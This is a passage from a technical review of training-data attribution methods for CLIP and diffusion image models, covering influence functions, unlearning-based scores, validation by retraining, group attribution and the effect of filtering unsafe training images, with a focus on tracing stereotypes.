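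*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduces the extended influence function for contrastive loss, or ECIF, which includes both. The positive part is the ordinary calculation applied to the pair's own matching task. For the negative part, the method gives the pair's entries in every other pair's loss a weight, ζ. The entries count fully at ζ = 1 and are removed at ζ = 0. The method uses the slope of the loss at ζ = 1 to estimate the effect of removing them. For the nurse image, this slope is the bicycle caption's share, 0.24, so the method predicts that the loss will fall by 0.24, while the actual fall is 0.28. ECIF adds up these slopes over the batch, takes the gradient of the sum and multiplies it by the inverse Hessian, as in the ordinary formula.

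The published formula for the negative part appears to have this fraction upside down. As written, it would give the most weight to wrong captions that the model rarely confuses with the right one. Anyone implementing the method should rederive the term from the loss.

Negative pairs can also contribute to stereotypes. Suppose a model places crime words closer to Black faces than to white ones. Pairs that show Black people with crime captions would contribute to this, but so would ordinary pictures of white people, because training pushes them away from crime captions in the same batch. Searching captions for crime words would not find those pictures.

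However, nobody has shown that ECIF can measure this in a web-scale model. Its developers fine-tuned a small add-on to a CLIP model with a few photographs each of foods, flowers and aircraft. Updating the model with ECIF took between an eighteenth and a tenth of the time needed for retraining. On the food photographs, accuracy was 84.80 per cent after retraining without the 10 per cent of examples that ECIF rated most valuable and 84.93 per cent after a random removal, a difference within the noise. ECIF did better at finding errors. When the researchers mislabelled between 10 and 30 per cent of a training set, the examples with the worst scores were all mislabelled. That helps with cleaning a corpus, but many of the pairs that contribute to a stereotype have accurate captions.

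### Pairs that a CLIP model memorises

Sometimes the question is whether a model has memorised one particular pair, such as a named person's photograph with an insulting caption. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, define this by comparing two CLIP models that differ only in whether their training data included the pair:

memorisation = alignment in the model trained with the pair − alignment in the model trained without it

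Alignment is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus their average similarities to unrelated captions and images. The researchers subtracted the second model's alignment because a plain photograph of a dog captioned "a dog" will be well aligned in any competent model, whether or not the pair was in the training data. To avoid training a new model for every pair, they measured thousands of pairs at once, including them all in one model's training data and leaving them all out of the other's.

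In one experiment on MS COCO, researchers gave wrong or imprecise captions to 500 of 5,000 image-caption pairs. The average memorisation score was 0.586 for these and 0.440 for the rest. Unusual or distorted images also had high scores, and the text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder. A model has to store a mismatched pair more or less individually, because nothing else in the corpus would lead it to connect that picture with those words. The abusive captions on innocent pictures that auditors found in LAION-400M may be memorised for the same reason.

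This experiment repeated its data more often than web-scale training does. The models passed through MS COCO 100 times, whereas the OpenCLIP models discussed earlier saw each pair about 32 times in LAION-400M and 15 times in LAION-2B. Memorisation is also the wrong measure for most stereotypes, because a model can learn from a hundred thousand ordinary pictures that nurses are women without memorising any of them.

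### Why scores for text-to-image models are noisy

The most direct way to estimate influence in a diffusion model is to use the gradient of its denoising loss in the influence formula. For the same image, this gradient changes with the amount of noise added and the random noise pattern. The network has to restore fine texture when there is little noise and predict the layout when there is a lot. A single comparison between a query and a training image therefore partly reflects the random draws, and averaging over many draws multiplies the computation required.

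In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (September 2026) compared giving the query and the training images the same noise with giving each its own. They rated each version of their method by how much the generated images changed after retraining without the top-scoring examples, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than random removal and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, the method scored 0.835 with shared noise and 0.758 with separate noise.

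They also object to the denoising loss itself, because a change in loss need not mean a change in the picture. Their method, TID, instead estimates how far the network's prediction would move if a training example were missing:

score of example i = average of (prediction with i − prediction without i)²

The average runs over noisy versions of the generated image, and a gradient formula like the one above replaces the retraining. Switching back to the denoising loss lowered the result from 0.835 to 0.757. TID squares the difference, so its scores are never negative and show that an example mattered, but not whether it made the output more or less likely. An investigator looking for the causes of a harmful image would have to work that out separately.

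### Attributing one concept within an image

A generated image combines many elements, and usually only one of them is the problem. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu. Applied to the whole image, TRAK returns other pencil drawings, but the character's owner would want to know which training images the model learned Pikachu from.

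Concept-TRAK isolates the concept with two prompts, here "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The network makes a prediction for each prompt from the same noisy picture, and the difference between the predictions is the direction that adds Pikachu without changing the style. Guidance uses the same kind of difference to strengthen a prompt's effect. The method then finds the gradient that would move the model's predictions further in this direction and uses it in place of the query's gradient in the influence formula. For each training image, it similarly finds the gradient that would move predictions towards that image.

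Two further steps reduce the noise. The program computes the noisy version of each training image by running the image generator backwards, which gives the same result every time, and it scales all gradients to the same length so that no single noise level dominates. In a test with known source images, the share of sources ranked in the top ten rose from 4 per cent with the ordinary denoising loss to 95.5 per cent with all the changes. Scaling the gradients contributed most to the rise, taking the share from 56.4 to 95.5 per cent.

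The query can be one generated image or a concept as the model generally represents it. Computing the training gradients for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 100,000 LAION images took 32 hours on an H100 graphics processor (GPU), compared with 16 hours for TRAK. After that, each concept took three minutes. At the same rate, computing the gradients for all of LAION-400M would take about 128,000 GPU hours.

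Tracing a stereotype requires more care in choosing which concept to isolate. If the prompt "a photo of a CEO" produces a man, isolating the concept "man" would mostly return pictures from which the model learned what men look like, when the question is why the word "CEO" leads to one. Park, Lai and colleagues also describe a version of the method in which a separate classifier defines the concept. Combining the prompt "CEO" with a gender classifier would come closer to answering that question, though their experiments do not include such a case.

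Zhang, Yang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, proposed a different way of isolating one factor. Their method, CADT, compares the network's internal activity under two conditions that differ only in that factor, and records how the difference grows and changes direction between denoising stages. It then searches for training images with similar records. In a test on images of coloured shapes, they generated red triangles, a combination missing from the training data. About 92 per cent of the top ten results had the right shape when they traced shape, and about 94 per cent had the right colour when they traced colour. The method did much worse on objects in paintings with five art styles, where the first result showed the right object only 30 per cent of the time. The CADT formula resembles the influence function but uses activity instead of gradients. The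 researchers also distinguish its scores from the effect of deleting an example and retraining, so CADT is better understood as a refined similarity search.

### Unlearning the generated image

Another approach reverses the question. Instead of removing each training image and checking the generated one, the investigator makes the model forget the generated image and checks which training images it forgets too. The group behind *Fast Data Attribution* introduced this method in 2024. It takes one step that raises the loss on the generated image, using a matrix computed from gradients (the Fisher information matrix) to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned. Each training image then receives the score

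score = loss after unlearning − loss before unlearning

For a small step, this score is proportional to the product of the two images' gradients with the inverse Fisher matrix between them. This is the influence function with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. Once the program has estimated the Fisher matrix from training gradients, it only has to run the model on each training image, without storing a gradient for each one. But it has to repeat these runs for every query.

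Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues compared the computing resources that attribution methods need on MS COCO, using one A100 graphics processor. D-TRAK is a version of TRAK for diffusion models that replaces the loss with the size of the network's prediction.

| Method | Time per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search with DINO | 11.6 milliseconds | 354 MB |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB |
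| TRAK | 3.76 minutes | 290 GB |
| Unlearning (improved version) | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB |
| Fast search trained on unlearning scores | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB |

For comparison, generating an image took 21.5 seconds and the training images occupied 19 GB. Unlearning gave the best attributions on most of the measures, but a single query over a corpus the size of LAION-400M would take more than a year on the same hardware.

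### Training a fast search to imitate a slow method

The last row of the table shows their solution. They generated 5,000 images, found the 10,000 training images most similar to each, and ranked these by unlearning. They then trained a small network on top of DINO's image features and CLIP's text features, so that the cosine similarity between two images' vectors predicted the rank. Once the network is trained, attribution is as quick as any similarity search, but the similarity reflects estimated influence instead of appearance.

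The 18.7 milliseconds do not include preparation time. If the time for unlearning grows in proportion to the number of images it scores, ranking 10,000 images for each of 5,000 queries would take about 1,140 GPU hours, as much as 500 complete queries with the slow method. A company that wants to attribute every image its customers generate would soon save more GPU time than that, but an investigator with one complaint would use less with the slow method.

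Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M. For each query, they used a CLIP search to select 100,000 candidates, or 0.025 per cent of the pairs, and ranked influence only among these. This excludes pairs that influenced the output but do not resemble the query. If a model draws pilots as men partly because men appear with machinery elsewhere in the corpus, a search for pictures resembling pilots may miss most of the relevant images.

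The fast search also gives only the order of the pairs, so its results look the same whether ten pairs account for nearly all of an output or a million pairs contribute almost equally. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to delete a few images or rebalance the corpus.

Liu and colleagues avoid the fixed set of candidates with TIDE, a fast version of TID. TIDE learns from comparisons between all the images in each training batch, whether or not they look alike, and uses the diffusion model's internal activity instead of a separate encoder. It answers a query in milliseconds, but it must be retrained for each new model and corpus. They tested it on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (a collection of paintings) and MS COCO.

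### What researchers have traced so far

Much of this research responds to concerns about copyright and payment for artists, and its test cases reflect that.

| Method | Outputs traced | Training data searched |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK on CLIP | Matches between an image and its caption | MS COCO |
| ECIF | Wrong labels and classification errors | Small fine-tuning sets |
| Concept-TRAK | Cartoon characters, art styles, objects and facial attributes, with nudity and violence as illustrations | 100,000 LAION images, and the celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ for the facial attributes |
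| Fast Data Attribution | Whole generated images | MS COCO, and 100,000 candidates per query from LAION-400M |
| TID and TIDE | Whole generated images | CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 and MS COCO |
| CADT | Shapes, colours, object classes and art styles | Synthetic shapes, CIFAR-100 and ArtBench |

Concept-TRAK comes closest to tracing harmful content. For nudity, Park, Lai and colleagues contrasted the prompt "person, nude, naked" with "person". For violence, they contrasted a list of words that included "zombie", "gore" and "skull" with an empty prompt. This second contrast probably captures horror films better than real violence. They show the top-scoring pictures but do not measure how many are relevant or whether deleting them would change the model. They also searched only 100,000 images, about 0.004 per cent of LAION-2B. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more, so most of the images it learned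 these concepts from were probably not in the sample.

There is even less evidence on stereotypes. The main experiments with these methods do not trace why a model links an occupation or a crime to a gender or racial group. Concept-TRAK's tests included the facial attribute "male", but the researchers set that attribute when generating the image instead of leaving gender unspecified.

### Choosing a method

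The choice of method depends most on access to the model and its training data. Without the model's weights, an investigator can only run a similarity search on a public corpus that might resemble the training data. This search finds candidate pairs to inspect but doesn't measure their influence. An investigator who has the weights but not the training data can use gradient methods to score pairs from a substitute such as LAION. A high score then shows how a pair would affect the model, but doesn't establish that the model trained on it.

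Someone who has both must still reduce the corpus to a size their compute can handle. At Concept-TRAK's rate, 100 GPU hours covers about 300,000 images. A sensible selection would combine the pairs that an audit has already flagged with a random sample of the rest. For nudity, it would include images that a safety classifier marked as unsafe and images it passed. If many of the passed images also score highly, the model is probably producing unsafe pictures partly from safe ones, and deleting the flagged images will not be enough.

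Unlearning needs little storage to trace a single generated image. After a one-off calculation of the Fisher matrix, the tracing takes about two hours per 100,000 training images. Concept-TRAK is the better choice when only one element of the image is harmful, or when the complaint concerns a concept in general. A fast search such as TIDE suits a developer who expects hundreds of queries about the same model. TRAK is the most developed option for a CLIP model. ECIF's negative part is worth adding when the complaint compares two groups, provided the investigator has corrected the formula and can reconstruct realistic batches.

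For stereotypes, the combined influence of many pairs matters more than the ranking of individual pairs. The top ten results for "nurse" may together account for only a tiny fraction of the association. The investigator should add up the scores within meaningful groups, such as all pairs that show women in medical settings, and then check each total by retraining a smaller model without that group.

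## Testing an attribution and attributing to groups of examples

An attribution score estimates what would happen if someone retrained the model without a certain image-text pair, so the direct check is to retrain. Researchers either train many models on random subsets of the corpus and compare the results with the scores' predictions, or remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the new model can still produce the output.

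### Predicting the results of retraining

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) together with TRAK. The researcher draws a number of random subsets of the corpus, typically half its size, and trains a model on each. For one query, such as a generated image, the attribution method has to predict how the output will vary between these models:

prediction for a subset = sum of the scores of all training examples in it

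LDS = rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs

The researcher then averages the result over many queries. A value of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a value of 0 means that its predictions were no better than chance. In an invented example, a method scores four training images, A to D, at 5, 3, 1 and 0. Someone trains a model on each pair of images and measures how well each model reproduces the query.

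| Training images | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| A and D | 5 | 3 | 0.64 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 5 |
| B and D | 3 | 5 | 0.58 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 |

The method swapped two neighbouring pairs of ranks, which gives an LDS of 0.89.

Computing the score requires training many models. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) trains three models on each of 64 random halves of the training set, 192 in all. *Daunce* (2025) uses 2,000 subsets. Training several models per subset helps average out the effect of random seeds. If random seeds accounted for half of the variance in the measured outputs, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with those outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation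 of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise.

The LDS has a more basic weakness for stereotypes. If 90 per cent of the nurses in a corpus are women, so are about 90 per cent of the nurses in any large random half of it. Models trained on these halves would depict nurses as women about equally often, and any small differences would mostly be noise. A high LDS on other queries is therefore weak evidence that the scores can predict the effect of removing a whole class of pictures.

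### Removing the highest-scoring images

In a leave-k-out test, the researcher removes the k training images with the highest scores for a generated image, retrains the model from scratch, and generates the image again from the same prompt and starting noise. The test depends on the fact that retraining a diffusion model normally changes such an image very little. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) shows very similar pictures from models trained with and without a random 40 per cent of the data. If removing the selected images changes the picture much more than removing the same number at random, the selection was probably right.

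Wang and colleagues, who developed the fast search trained on unlearning scores, ran this test on a medium-sized diffusion model trained on about 100,000 MS COCO images. They measured how much the loss on each of 110 generated images rose after retraining. The table gives the average rise in thousandths.

| Method | 500 images removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
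| Similarity search with DINO | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 5.77 | 7.05 |
| Fast search trained on unlearning scores | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning (improved version) | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |

Even removing random images raises the loss by about 3.5, and removing 4,000 raises it no more than removing 500. This rise comes from retraining itself, so it should be subtracted from the other figures. After this subtraction, similarity search achieves a little under two thirds of the effect of unlearning when 4,000 images are removed, and does better than TRAK. Similarity search is a reasonable way for an investigator with little computing power to find a few thousand relevant images, but it is much worse at finding the most important few hundred.

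Serrà and colleagues tested diffusion models with 100 to 146 million weights on three datasets of small pictures. To save computation, they combined the removals for 20 generated images, taking out the top 2 per cent of the data for each and up to 40 per cent in total, and repeated this six times. They measured the probability that a picture changes more after the method's removals than a picture does after random ones, so 0.5 is chance. DAS is another influence method for diffusion models. MUCS, their own unlearning method, makes the model forget the generated image while continuing to train it on the real data.

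| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search with DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Similarity search with CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Unlearning (original version) | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

Similarity search did as well as the established influence methods on MS COCO, which is closest to a web corpus because its photographs have captions. It took seconds per image instead of more than an hour and a half.

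Unlearning came first in one of the two tests and close to chance in the other. Serrà and colleagues re-implemented the earlier version of the method and tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10. Their implementation also selected many of the same training images whatever the query. Its selections for two different generated images overlapped by 26 to 40 per cent, compared with 11 per cent or less for every other method. It had probably found images that are easily disturbed by any change to the model. Because of this overlap, they also removed fewer different images in total for this method, which made a large change less likely. Each team's own method came first in its own test, so an outside comparison would be better evidence than either test.

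No test of this kind exists for a model as large as the ones people complain about. Wang and colleagues did not attempt one on Stable Diffusion because repeated retraining would take too much computation. They checked their fast search on that model only against the slower unlearning method. The tests also measure whether one particular picture changes, but a retrained model might draw a different CEO who is still a man. To test an attribution for a stereotype, a researcher would have to generate many pictures of CEOs before and after retraining and compare the share of men.

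### Why a few examples rarely explain a stereotype

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 pictures of nurses, and 90,000 of them show women. Removing the 500 most influential pictures of women lowers the share of women from 90 to 89.95 per cent. Reaching an even split would require removing 80,000.

The same holds to a lesser degree for ordinary generated images. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, trained 24 models on between 256 and 162,770 images, using a design that let them remove the influence of any part of the data exactly. For each generated image, they removed each unit of training data in turn and recorded the largest change from any one removal. A unit was a single image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. The largest change shrank steadily as the corpus grew. A power law fitted the differences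 in pixels well (R² = 0.85) and the differences in meaning, measured with OpenCLIP, less well (R² = 0.59).

A larger corpus also makes each unit a smaller fraction of the whole, which might fully explain the decline. To check, Dai and Gifford divided a dataset of handwritten digits into 96 random units, so that each removal always took about 1 per cent of the data. The decline persisted, and they also confirmed it by ordinary retraining of 1,282 separate models on the digits.

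Their conclusion that outputs are "often unattributable" applies to single units of data, so it does not rule out attribution to groups. If two people's photographs are interchangeable, removing either one will not change the generated image, but the image may still depend on having one of them. Random units also differ from the groups behind a stereotype. A model can learn from the remaining digits what it would have learned from a random hundredth of them, but no other data can replace all the pictures of female nurses. A single example can also matter if the model has memorised it.

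The most direct search for single causes of a bias used a text-only language model. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public, to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted the model as biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer in more than 65 per cent of 30 attempts, which happened for 1,590 prompts. For each of these, they searched the 2.15 million examples from one stage of fine-tuning for a similar request with a short reply containing the model's answer.

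Some of the matches were persuasive. Before fine-tuning, the model named the lion more often than any other big cat, 31 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning data contain a request for a random popular big cat with the reply "Tiger", and the fine-tuned model named the tiger 87 per cent of the time. But Vo and colleagues found such matches for only a small fraction of the biases, and think that most come from patterns spread over many examples.

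The search may have missed some single causes because it covered only requests that contained the word "random" and every key word of the prompt. It also excluded the much larger body of pretraining text, where the most persistent preferences seem to originate. Among answers that also stayed the same under almost all rewordings of the question, 62 per cent matched the model's top answer before fine-tuning, compared with 21 per cent among the answers most sensitive to wording.

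The result applies most directly to the language model inside a chat model that accepts images. It is only suggestive for CLIP and text-to-image models, because Vo and colleagues tested no images and a preference for monarch butterflies is not a stereotype about people. Still, biases caused by a single example are probably rarer in image-text data. A fine-tuning example can contain the biased answer itself, but a captioned photograph of a nurse shows one nurse and contains no general claim about nurses.

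### When individual scores do not add up

When thousands of image-text pairs are responsible together, adding up their scores can badly misestimate their combined effect if the pairs can replace one another. For example, stock photographs and recruitment adverts might both mostly show nurses as women, so a model could learn the association from either group.

| Training data | Women among generated nurses |
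|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 90% |
| Without the stock photographs | 90% |
| Without the recruitment adverts | 90% |
| Without either | 55% |

An investigator who tested each group separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for 35 percentage points. Scores for individual pictures would also miss this effect, because when one picture is removed, all the pictures that could replace it remain. Each score and their sum would therefore be close to zero.

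Adding the effects of removing each group separately can also overestimate the effect of removing both. If a model needs both pictures of knives and pictures of frightened faces to compose a threatening scene, removing either group eliminates the scene, so the sum counts the same loss twice.

One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a group's effect over every possible order of removing the groups. Removing the stock photographs has no effect if they go first and a 35-point effect if they go after the adverts, so their Shapley value is 17.5 points. The adverts have the same value, and the two add up to the correct total. But this method requires a model for every combination of groups, or 1,024 models for ten groups. A single number per group also doesn't show that the groups are interchangeable. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes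 a related point about the LDS, which rates only sums of individual scores, so the paper tests predictions for combinations of groups separately.

### Forgetting a group instead of retraining

The standard for judging a group is leave-one-group-out retraining, in which researchers train the model again without that group. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, approximate this by unlearning. They start from the finished model and train it briefly to behave as if it had never seen the group. The score compares how well the two models account for a generated image:

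score of a group = ELBO in the full model − ELBO in the model that has unlearned the group

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower limit on the log probability that a model assigns to an image, and researchers can compute it from the model's denoising errors. The researchers unlearn each group once and can then score any number of images. A positive score means that the image became less likely after unlearning, so the group helped to produce it.

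The brief training has to remove the group's influence without damaging anything else. One part of the loss keeps the model's predictions for all other images close to the original ones. The other part trains the model to restore noisy versions of the group's images towards similar images from the remaining data. For text-to-image models, GUDA keeps each prompt's subject but replaces the unwanted style with another, and trains the model to respond to the original prompt as it used to respond to the altered one.

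Murata and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10, using its ten object classes as the groups and 2,048 generated images. They also retrained the model without each class in turn and checked how often each method picked the class whose removal had the greatest effect.

| Method | Correct top class | Time for all images |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| DAS, summarised by class | 71.6% | 35 hours 24 minutes |
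| Similarity search with CLIP | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| D-TRAK, summarised by class | 60.9% | 30 hours 30 minutes |
| TRAK, summarised by class | 11.8% | 30 hours 58 minutes |
| Retraining without each class | 100% by definition | 207 hours 47 minutes |

GUDA was about 100 times as fast as retraining. Its lead over DAS in accuracy is too small to mean much, so its advantage over the best individual scores on this test is speed. GUDA's accuracy depends heavily on the unlearning technique. When the researchers substituted a popular method for erasing concepts, accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent, below that of similarity search.

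In a second, harder test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles and attributed 320 images to 16 of them, with prompts that described a style without naming it. GUDA identified the right style for 45.6 per cent of the images, CLIP similarity for 33.8 per cent, and the original method of unlearning the generated image for 4.7 per cent, slightly below the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. GUDA took 8 hours 54 minutes, compared with 46 hours 8 minutes for the retraining. It was only about five times faster because the retraining was also fine-tuning from an existing model, which takes much less computation than training from scratch.

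In both tests, GUDA was much better at identifying the most important group than at ranking all of them. Its rank correlations with the retraining results were 0.27 for the object classes and 0.24 for the styles. This performance may be enough to select a group for a closer look, but not to divide responsibility among several groups.

An investigator could not use GUDA unchanged to trace a stereotype, because it requires groups that do not overlap, and a stock photograph of a female nurse belongs to several. Murata and colleagues also caution that using demographic groups would require careful thought about fairness. Because GUDA unlearns one group at a time, it would also give both groups in the nurse example a score of zero. An investigator can unlearn two groups together, but would need to suspect beforehand that they are interchangeable.

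### Models built for exact removal

Developers can avoid approximation if they plan for removal before training. Dai and Gifford's models consist of many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switch off every network trained on it, and the remaining networks form exactly the model they would have had without that image. Dai says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that such ensembles work poorly with little data. By standard measures, though, the ensembles' images were about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same datasets.

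In November 2026 the group that developed GUDA published a design for removing whole sources, such as one artist's portfolio. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, start from a fixed image generator, SDXL, and train a small add-on to its weights for each source, using that source's data alone. At generation time, the program combines them:

weights of the combined model = weights of SDXL + sum over sources of (relevance to the prompt × add-on)

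Each source's relevance score comes only from its own captions, and a rule fixed in advance turns the scores into shares. If a network trained on all the sources set the shares, it would retain traces of a source after its removal, and the result of removing it would no longer be exact. With the fixed rule, dropping a source's add-on gives the same model as rebuilding everything without that source. In all 72 removals tested for each of seven versions of the rule, the two methods produced images that were identical to the last bit.

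Murata and colleagues tried the design with four invented artists and five invented characters. When a prompt called for a character in an artist's style, the best version produced both the character and the style in 64 per cent of images. A single add-on trained on all the data did so in 21 per cent, so allowing exact removal did not make these combinations less reliable. However, the images matched the whole prompt less well than plain SDXL's did, partly because they left out the described scene more often.

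The design also allowed the researchers to test interchangeable sources, by adding near-duplicates of two characters. Each character disappeared from the pictures only when they removed both versions of it. Removing one version raised the loss on the generated image by less than half as much as removing both.

The main drawback is that a developer must build the model this way from the start. The method cannot be used on an existing model trained on everything together, and its guarantee does not cover the data used to train SDXL. If SDXL already draws most nurses as women, removing add-ons will not show which web pictures caused this. The design is better suited to harmful material in a collection that a company adds later, such as a client's advertising archive.

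### A CLIP habit traced to a class of captions

Instead of scoring individual pairs, researchers can also train new models with and without a suspicious class of pairs. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, used this approach to explain why CLIP models often match a picture to a caption by reading words printed in the picture. The tracing is unusually complete, although the association is not a harmful one about people.

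Lin and colleagues first audited nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images with text-recognition software. It found writing in 54.6 per cent of them, and in a third of all the images at least one written word also appeared in the caption. They call such captions parrot captions. LAION's filter helps explain why they are so common. The average similarity between images with writing and their captions, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP model, was 0.336. It fell to 0.297 when the researchers painted over the writing, but only to 0.326 when they painted over similar random areas. A filter that uses this similarity will therefore favour pictures that contain writing, such as those of posters, book covers and slides.

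The researchers then trained CLIP models on subsets of 3 million pairs each, using the same settings for every model. The table shows how often one of the models correctly classified photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

| Training pairs | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.1% |
| Images without writing | 16.2% |
| Only images with writing | 5.2% |
| Images with writing that the caption does not repeat | 13.2% |
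| Images with writing that makes up at least 30% of the caption's words | 2.9% |

The model trained only on images with writing was also the best at matching a word to a plain picture of that word. The last two rows show that most of the harm to object recognition came from captions that repeated the writing, because the model could match those pairs by reading and learned little about objects. When the captions didn't repeat the writing, accuracy was 3 points lower than with images without writing, and about the same as with a random selection.

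Finally, Lin and colleagues trained a larger model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected writing. The average similarity between a word and an image of that word written out was 0.163, compared with 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. Part of that gap may reflect the size of the corpus. On two unfiltered DataComp collections, this similarity rose from 0.268 with 128 million pairs to 0.338 with 1.28 billion. But the model trained without writing scored well below even the one trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs, so removing images with writing probably weakened the tendency to match words with images of their written form.

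This case was easier to test than most stereotypes would be, because software can detect writing in a picture fairly reliably, the suspicious pairs made up a third of the corpus, and deleting them left plenty of data. A study of crime captions could still use the same design, training models on equally large subsets that differ only in who appears with crime words. A random subset of the same size would show how much of the change comes from having less data. The comparison between repeated and unrepeated writing suggests a further control, which would keep the same people in the pictures but change the captions.

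## Removing unsafe images before training

Researchers have also studied unsafe imagery by training models with and without it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the text-to-image model PRX from scratch on seven corpora that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They generated 10,000 images from each trained model, using the same prompts, and assessed them with four safety classifiers. The main figures come from one of these, LlavaGuard, which they had also used to identify the unsafe training images.

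These corpora combined three public collections of synthetic images, rather than images scraped from the web. FLUX, an image generator from Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, produced most of them, and Midjourney produced the rest. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2 per cent of the roughly 8 million images.

### Separating the share from the number

A corpus with a larger share of unsafe images usually also contains more of them, so an ordinary comparison cannot show whether the share or the number matters. Friedrich and colleagues varied the two separately.

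| Images in corpus | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000, with repeats | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with repeats | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The corpora in the second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the unsafe rate is 5.6 points higher where those images make up a larger share of the corpus. At a 1.2 per cent share, the 8-million corpus has eight times as many unsafe images as the 1-million corpus, but their unsafe rates are not significantly different. The rate was higher with only 100,000 images, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

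This is partly because every model processed 25.6 million examples, counting repeats. Whatever the size of the corpus, a 1.2 per cent share of unsafe images meant that a model processed about 310,000 of them, and a 9.6 per cent share meant about 2.5 million. The table therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of the share from that of the number processed.

To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of how often the model encounters them, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on a corpus with a 0.6 per cent share. This doubled the encounters, but the unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4 per cent halfway through training to 18.8 per cent at the end. Doubling the share to 1.2 per cent at the normal training length gave a rate of 20.0 per cent. These results support the researchers' view that the share matters more, but the difference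 is small, the rates come from only 4,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the 0.6 per cent model only once.

Removing a given fraction of unsafe images should therefore help about as much in a corpus of 8 million images as in one of 1 million. Nobody has tested whether this holds for web corpora with billions of images.

### How much filtering removes

The part of the unsafe output that depends on the flagged images is

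attributable share = (rate with the images − rate without them) ÷ rate with the images

For the original corpus, the attributable share is (20.6 − 16.6) ÷ 20.6, or about a fifth. The choice of classifier makes little difference, as the share is between 16 and 23 per cent for all four.

Friedrich and colleagues give a higher figure, estimating that filtering removes about 35 per cent of the risk from adversarial prompts. But they compare the filtered model with one trained on 5 per cent unsafe images, a share they created by repeating images. Compared with a model trained on the collections' original share, filtering lowers the unsafe rate on adversarial prompts from 22.8 to 18.3 per cent, again a fifth. They also describe a 17-fold amplification, from 1.2 per cent unsafe training images to 20.6 per cent unsafe outputs. This ratio means little, because nine tenths of the prompts were adversarial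 and the model produced 16.6 per cent unsafe outputs even when trained without any flagged images.

The first unsafe images added to a corpus have the largest effect. Going from no unsafe images to 1.2 per cent adds 4 points to the unsafe rate, while going from 5 to 9.6 per cent adds less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at about 27 per cent. It fits well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the seven corpora have only four different unsafe shares. The levelling off may also come partly from repetition, since the more contaminated corpora repeat the same unsafe images instead of adding new ones. A corpus with 800,000 different unsafe images might behave differently.

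The unsafe rate rises most steeply when the share of unsafe training images is small, so a filter that misses many of these images will reduce the rate by less than its users might expect. On the 4,000-prompt sample, the unsafe rate was 20.0 per cent with the original share of unsafe images, 18.4 per cent with half of it and 15.6 per cent with none. Removing half of the unsafe images therefore achieved only a little over a third of the benefit of removing all of them.

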